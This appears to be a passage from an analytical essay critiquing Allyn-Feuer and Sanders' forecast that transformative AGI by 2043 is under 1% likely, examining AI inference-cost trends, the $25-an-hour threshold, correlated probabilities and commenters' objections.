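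Part of the gap comes from what the two studies measured. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score, while Zhu tracked prices across the market. Epoch AI's approach suits the $25 question better, because a company replacing workers would look for the cheapest adequate model. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest capable models, and their price per token fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable they had to be, whereas a 13-fold fall is 92%. The disagreement remains unresolved because Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

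### Why the best AI can still cost more

The newest AI capabilities often get more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models tend to be larger, and many generate long chains of reasoning before answering. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on reasoning puzzles.

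The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will persist. As gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes his argument, a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but someone has to pay for inference every time a model does a job, so harder problems will keep costing more if they need more thinking. Epoch AI accepted his logic but disputed the assumption that a given amount of thinking stays expensive.

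Ord's argument and Epoch AI's data can both be right, because the argument is about what an AGI will cost when it first appears and the data are about how quickly that cost falls afterwards. The first system able to do nearly all human work will be at the frontier, and it may well reason at length about every task.

### How long a 40,000-fold fall takes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the cost of running a human-level AGI on 2023 hardware at about $1 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, that cost must fall by a factor of 40,000. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of 40,000 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year, so modest differences in the yearly factor change the time a great deal.

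| What falls in cost | Yearly factor | Years to fall 40,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, from better chips (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 1.27 | 44 |
| Tokens at constant capability (Zhu) | 1.7 | 21 |
| A given score, from better algorithms (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 | 10 |
| A given score with open models, from chips and algorithms (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.6 | 7 |
| A given score with the cheapest model (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 4 |

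The 13-fold rate is probably too fast for this purpose. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance, until competitors catch up. The $1 million figure is the rental price of chips, which includes no such premium, so that part of the price decline doesn't apply to it. The 4.6-fold rate for open models is a better match and gives about seven years.

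Prices also fall more slowly as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate then stayed at 4.7-fold, a 40,000-fold fall would take a little over five years in total. If it kept slowing at the same pace, the total fall would level off at around 4,400-fold. Nobody knows which path prices would follow more closely for a capability that doesn't exist yet.

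Software improvements can lower the cost of having AI do a kind of work only after someone has built a system that can do it. Nobody could make a 75% score on the science exam cheaper before a model had scored 75%. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The savings have already begun for some kinds of work, but transformative AGI has to do nearly all kinds, so the date they can begin for transformative AGI depends on the last ones AI becomes able to do.

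The essay's 38-fold hardware gain by 2043 leaves software to supply the remaining factor of about 1,050. At threefold a year, that takes a little over six years, so an AGI that initially needed as much computation as the essay's estimate for a brain would have to exist by about autumn 2036. If it arrived at the start of 2040, its work would still cost about $1,000 an hour in 2043. Sanders thought that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period, which would leave little time for prices to fall.

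The first AGI might need far less computation than that, which would shorten the wait. But the essay's ten bands already have to cover software progress up to 2043, so adding the threefold trend would count that progress twice. The fair criticism is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the bands without using any trend, and progress since then has been fast.

It is also uncertain whether a trend in test scores applies to jobs. Developers can train a small, cheap model to do well on a familiar kind of exam without making it equally good at anything else. Zhu was able to check nine benchmarks for test questions that had leaked into training data, and found signs consistent with leakage in six. Removing those six cut the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30% under one of Zhu's three methods. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that finished work also requires retries, checking and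 a person willing to sign it off, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly.

### The $25 bar on a hypothetical project

An invented example shows how the $25 bar would apply to a large software project. Suppose a company used AI in 2026 to rewrite a big program in another programming language. The work took three and a half months, the AI cost $120,000, and without AI a whole team would have needed a year or two.

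Suppose the team would have had six people, each working 2,000 hours a year. The job would then have taken 12,000 to 24,000 hours. The table also counts the cost of human supervision, assuming that each supervisor worked full time for the three and a half months, or about 580 hours, at $100 an hour.

| Human supervision | Total cost | Cost per hour if the team needed one year | Cost per hour if the team needed two years |
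|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | $120,000 | $10 | $5 |
| One engineer | $178,000 | $15 | $7 |
| Four people | $353,000 | $29 | $15 |

Only the most pessimistic combination exceeds $25, and supervisors account for about two thirds of that cost. The essay's threshold applies only to the AI's cost. If the four supervisors' hours count as work that the AI did not replace, the AI cost about $12 for each hour it replaced. A smaller team would make the result worse, since three people working for one year would double every figure in the one-year column.

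Rewriting a program suits AI better than most work because the old program defines exactly what the new one has to do, and engineers can check one against the other. If a real project cost this much, we could use its bill to estimate roughly how much computation the work needed. At the essay's 2023 prices, $10 buys an hour of 4e15 FLOPS, and three years of 27% annual improvement raise that to about 8e15. That falls within the essay's lowest band, which tops out at 1e16. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance that AGI as a whole would fall in that band.

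## What a higher probability does to the total

The inference-cost step is only one of ten factors. The other nine multiply to

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If AGI were certain to cost less than $25 an hour and nothing else changed, the forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. The table gives the totals for smaller increases in that probability. Only the 16% and the 0.4% come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the rest are calculated from their numbers. The last column also assumes that there will certainly be enough chips and power, which removes the 46% factor.

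| Brain estimate | Chance that AGI costs less than $25 an hour | Total, other nine factors unchanged | Total, chips and power also certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 16% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 10 times lower | 26% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 100 times lower | 36% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 times lower | 46% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 times lower, near Cotra's figure | 66% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Irrelevant, because low cost is certain | 100% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

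The total passes the 1% in the essay's title once the step reaches about 40%. Dropping the thousandfold factor for complex neurons is enough to raise the step that far. But the objection alone can't bring the total near the contest judges' estimates, the lowest of which was about 10%. Even if cheap inference, good robots and enough chips were all certain, the total would be only 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that readers who substituted their own numbers would find it difficult to get above 10%.

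All of this assumes that someone can change their mind about the cost of AGI and leave the other factors alone.

### What else changes if AGI needs less computation

Sanders conceded that the brain estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too high, but said that correcting it wouldn't much change the probabilities of later steps, because those are already conditional on success at the inference-cost step. For example, the 46% for chips and power is the chance of building enough of both given that AGI costs less than $25 an hour.

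This would work only if AGI cost much the same in the successful cases whichever brain estimate is right, but those cases tend to be cheaper when the estimate is lower. On the essay's two distributions, AGI costs less than $2.50 an hour, a tenth of the limit, in 37% of the successful cases. That share rises to 72% with a brain estimate 100 times lower, and to 85% with one 100,000 times lower. An AGI that costs a tenth as much needs roughly a tenth as many chips, so manufacturers have far fewer to build. Running 100 million AGIs would take a billion H100s if each needed ten, but 100 million if each needed one. The 46% should therefore rise somewhat even for the small correction Sanders was willing to make, and considerably for a large one.

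His answer also doesn't cover the factors that come before the cost step. Sanders said the 60% for algorithms was the chance of having ones that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". If human-level work needs much less computation than the essay supposes, more algorithms will meet that standard. He described the 40% for fast learning as closely tied to timing, since an AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. An AGI that needs less computation would probably arrive sooner and have longer to learn. It would also leave more time to absorb delays from wars and depressions, and Sanders agreed that these would then be much less likely to push transformative AGI past 2043.

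Suppose someone lowers the brain estimate by five orders of magnitude and, for these reasons, raises algorithms to 80%, fast learning to 60%, and chips and power to 80%. With robots at 60% and the five derailment factors still multiplying to 37.7%, the total is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.66 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.377 = 0.057, or 5.7%.

Only the 66% follows from the essay's method. The three raised figures are guesses, but together they multiply the total by about 3.5, nearly as much as the change in the cost step does.

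### Double counting

Christiano thought the factors were poorly separated, because algorithms and computing power mostly trade off against each other. He guessed that 2013 machine learning could do more or less anything 2023 machine learning could, given much more computation and some fiddling. If so, whether "the algorithms for AGI" exist depends on how much computation they may use, and the cost step then counts that computation again. He remarked that the cost step on its own seemed to imply the conclusion, because an AI that replaces an hour of human work for less than $25 is most of what transformative AGI means.

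Sanders' word "realistic" allows a rough estimate of the overlap. Four of the essay's ten bands contain AGIs that need at least ten times the brain estimate. An AGI has to run to learn, so it's hard to see how one of these could learn nearly every human task with a realistic amount of computation. If the algorithms factor already excludes them, the cost step shouldn't count them as failures again. If this reading is right, the double counting is a real but modest error. Spreading the four bands' 40% evenly over the other six raises the step from 15.6% to 26% and the total to about 0.65%.

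Christiano's deeper objection used an analogy. If five quantities each vary around an average, the chance that their sum is above its own average is one half. Someone who requires every quantity to be above average gets (1/2)^5, or about 3%, because they ignore cases in which a large surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in another. Sanders answered that the essay's probabilities are conditional. Christiano said this didn't help, and he was right. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but the question is how likely their sum is to be above average.

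The analogy doesn't fit every factor. The limit of $25 an hour is part of the definition of transformative AGI, so an AGI that costs $250 an hour doesn't qualify, however good its algorithms are. Within the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do let better chips make up for demanding software. Robots are a mixed case. Christiano argued that the robots an AGI needs depend on how good the AGI is, since a very powerful one could manage with existing bodies. Sanders replied that existing bodies couldn't do most human jobs even with a human-level mind in control. As evidence, he said that many people would operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly anyone was hiring them to do it. That's a good reason to give robots a separate factor. The objection is much stronger against separate factors for algorithms, learning speed, running cost and chip production, because all of these steps get easier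 if AGI needs less computation.

Sanders asked Christiano for his own probabilities for the ten events. Christiano said he couldn't give them because he didn't know well enough what the events referred to. They agreed that they differed most on how quickly AI would speed up its own improvement. Sanders wrote that if it did so quickly, the essay's conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent".

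### Correlation and the multiple-stage fallacy

Another EA Forum commenter objected to multiplying the probabilities because cheap inference and massive chip production are strongly correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the correlation is massive and that the 46% already includes it. Mathematically, this fully answers the objection, since conditional probabilities can be multiplied however closely the events are related.

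It is much harder to be sure that a forecaster's numbers really are conditional. Imagine five steps and a forecaster who can't tell whether AI progress is generally easy or generally hard, and thinks each equally likely. If it's easy, every step has an 80% chance, and if it's hard, every step has a 20% chance. Each step looks like 50% on its own, and five of those multiply to 3%. The true chance of all five is

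(0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.164, or about 16%.

Proper conditioning gives the same 16%. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so the probability of each further success should rise from 50% to 68%, then 76%, and on towards 80%. A forecaster who raises these probabilities too little can end up with a total several times too low while believing they have accounted for the correlation.

For this reason, some readers wanted the forecast to include a margin of error, and one suggested, half joking, 0.1% to 50%. Sanders replied that confidence intervals over probabilities don't make much sense to him, since a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether something will happen. His point is fair for a single event, but doubt about a premise that several factors share should change the 0.4% itself, as it does in the example.

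Commenters found places where the conditioning looked incomplete. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a severe depression about a 10% chance over 20 years in a world on track for transformative AGI, the same as their ordinary base rate. But a world with such productive AI might be much less likely to have one. The paper's war factor relied heavily on Taiwan, where TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips, but Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that had massively expanded chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be too anchored to the present. Even removing the war and depression factors altogether raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

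Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a better defence on chips. They thought an early AGI might take 3e30 to 3e35 operations to train, and an AGI can't help build the chip factories that its own training requires. Only its weaker predecessors can help, and Sanders expected those to speed things up roughly in line with existing trends.

Several readers said the forecast commits the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses for listing many stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a tiny number. With enough stages, this makes almost anything look unlikely, including things that happen. But businesses use the same method to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and one contributor to the debate said it works much better there than guessing the final rate directly. Naming the fallacy therefore doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.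 A critic has to identify a route the essay missed or a number that is wrong, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders repeatedly asked for both.

### Events that could speed AGI up

One commenter pointed out some missed routes in an exchange that began with a puzzle about timing. The first five factors multiply to about 1%, so if all five come true by 2043, they will probably do so only shortly before then, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders replied that AGI would come well before transformative AGI, and that derailments are events that prevent transformative AGI in a world that would otherwise have reached it.

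The commenter accepted this and asked why the essay had no events that work in the opposite direction. Three possibilities were an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods the field with investment. Giving each a 5% chance of putting an off-track world back on track produces this sum:

- Chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 = 1%
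- Chance of no derailment if on track: 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 38%
- Chance of at least one rescue if off track: 1 − 0.95³ = 14%
- Total: 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14.2%

Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly allowed for these scenarios and that including them gives much higher numbers. He said it was "very reasonable to do so".

He may have conceded too much, because the sum applies all three rescues to 99% of possible worlds, including those where nobody has invented AGI and so an expensive AGI can't help. On the essay's numbers, worlds with a fast-learning AGI that is too expensive to use make up 20% of the total (0.24 × 0.84). A 5% chance of rescue in those worlds adds one percentage point to the forecast instead of five. A race or a boom could happen in any world, but to succeed it might have to supply the algorithms, cheap inference, robots and chips all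 at once. The commenter admitted that off-track worlds may often miss the deadline by decades, which would make them harder to rescue than on-track worlds are to derail.

The asymmetry is still a serious flaw. With only a 1% chance for each rescue, the same sum gives 3.3%, about eight times the published forecast. One of those rescues, an expensive AGI that helps to make itself affordable, is the case that people who expect AI costs to keep falling have in mind. It alone contributes one percentage point, more than twice the original 0.4%.

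### Expensive AI can still be dangerous

Another reader thought the cost step should not be there at all. Open Philanthropy's real interest was the existential threat, and a superhuman AGI could threaten humanity at $1 million an hour. It could also do without robots. Removing those two factors gives

0.4% ÷ (0.16 × 0.6) = about 4%,

and removing chip production as well gives about 9%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered arguments of this kind by saying that they had used the contest's main definition, which includes the limit on cost. When someone suggested that an AGI could hire people instead of using robots, the reply was that it would be silly to call all work automated if the chief executive is an AGI and "everyone still has to go to work". Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans.

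That defends the 0.4% as an answer to the question Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose. It also means the 0.4% is not an estimate of the danger from AI by 2043, and Sanders, who called AI safety important and neglected, didn't offer it as one. The 4% isn't a good estimate either, because it is still the probability of a scenario that includes both an AGI that learns faster than people and enough chip production to replace most workers. A dangerous system might need neither.

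### Later forecasts and a bet

Neither author appears to have published a revised forecast. In the 2023 discussion, Sanders guessed "without much thought" that the chance of transformative AGI by 2053 might be 3%, more than seven times the figure for 2043. He imagined progress as an S-shaped curve that might not turn steeply upward within 20 years, but said he was much more open-minded about 40 years.

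Sanders also made a bet with Barnett on a related question. Barnett had defined transformative AI partly by its effects, such as a year in which world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%. Sanders objected that Barnett had modeled when someone could train an AGI and then assumed those effects would follow. The terms of their bet appear in Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*. If either output or energy use rises that much in a year by January 1, 2043, Sanders pays Barnett whatever $4,000 of an American stock index fund, bought on July 1, 2023, is then worth. Otherwise Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 of the same fund. Caplan, an economist who expects permits and politics to hold AI back, made a similar bet with Barnett on output alone, at the same odds.

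At four to one, Sanders comes out ahead on average if the chance of a jump is below 20%, so the bet is consistent with a forecast of 0.4% but also with one 40 times higher. The bet also doesn't test the $25 limit, because AI could set off a boom while it was still too expensive for most jobs. Sanders would then lose the bet even though the forecast was right.
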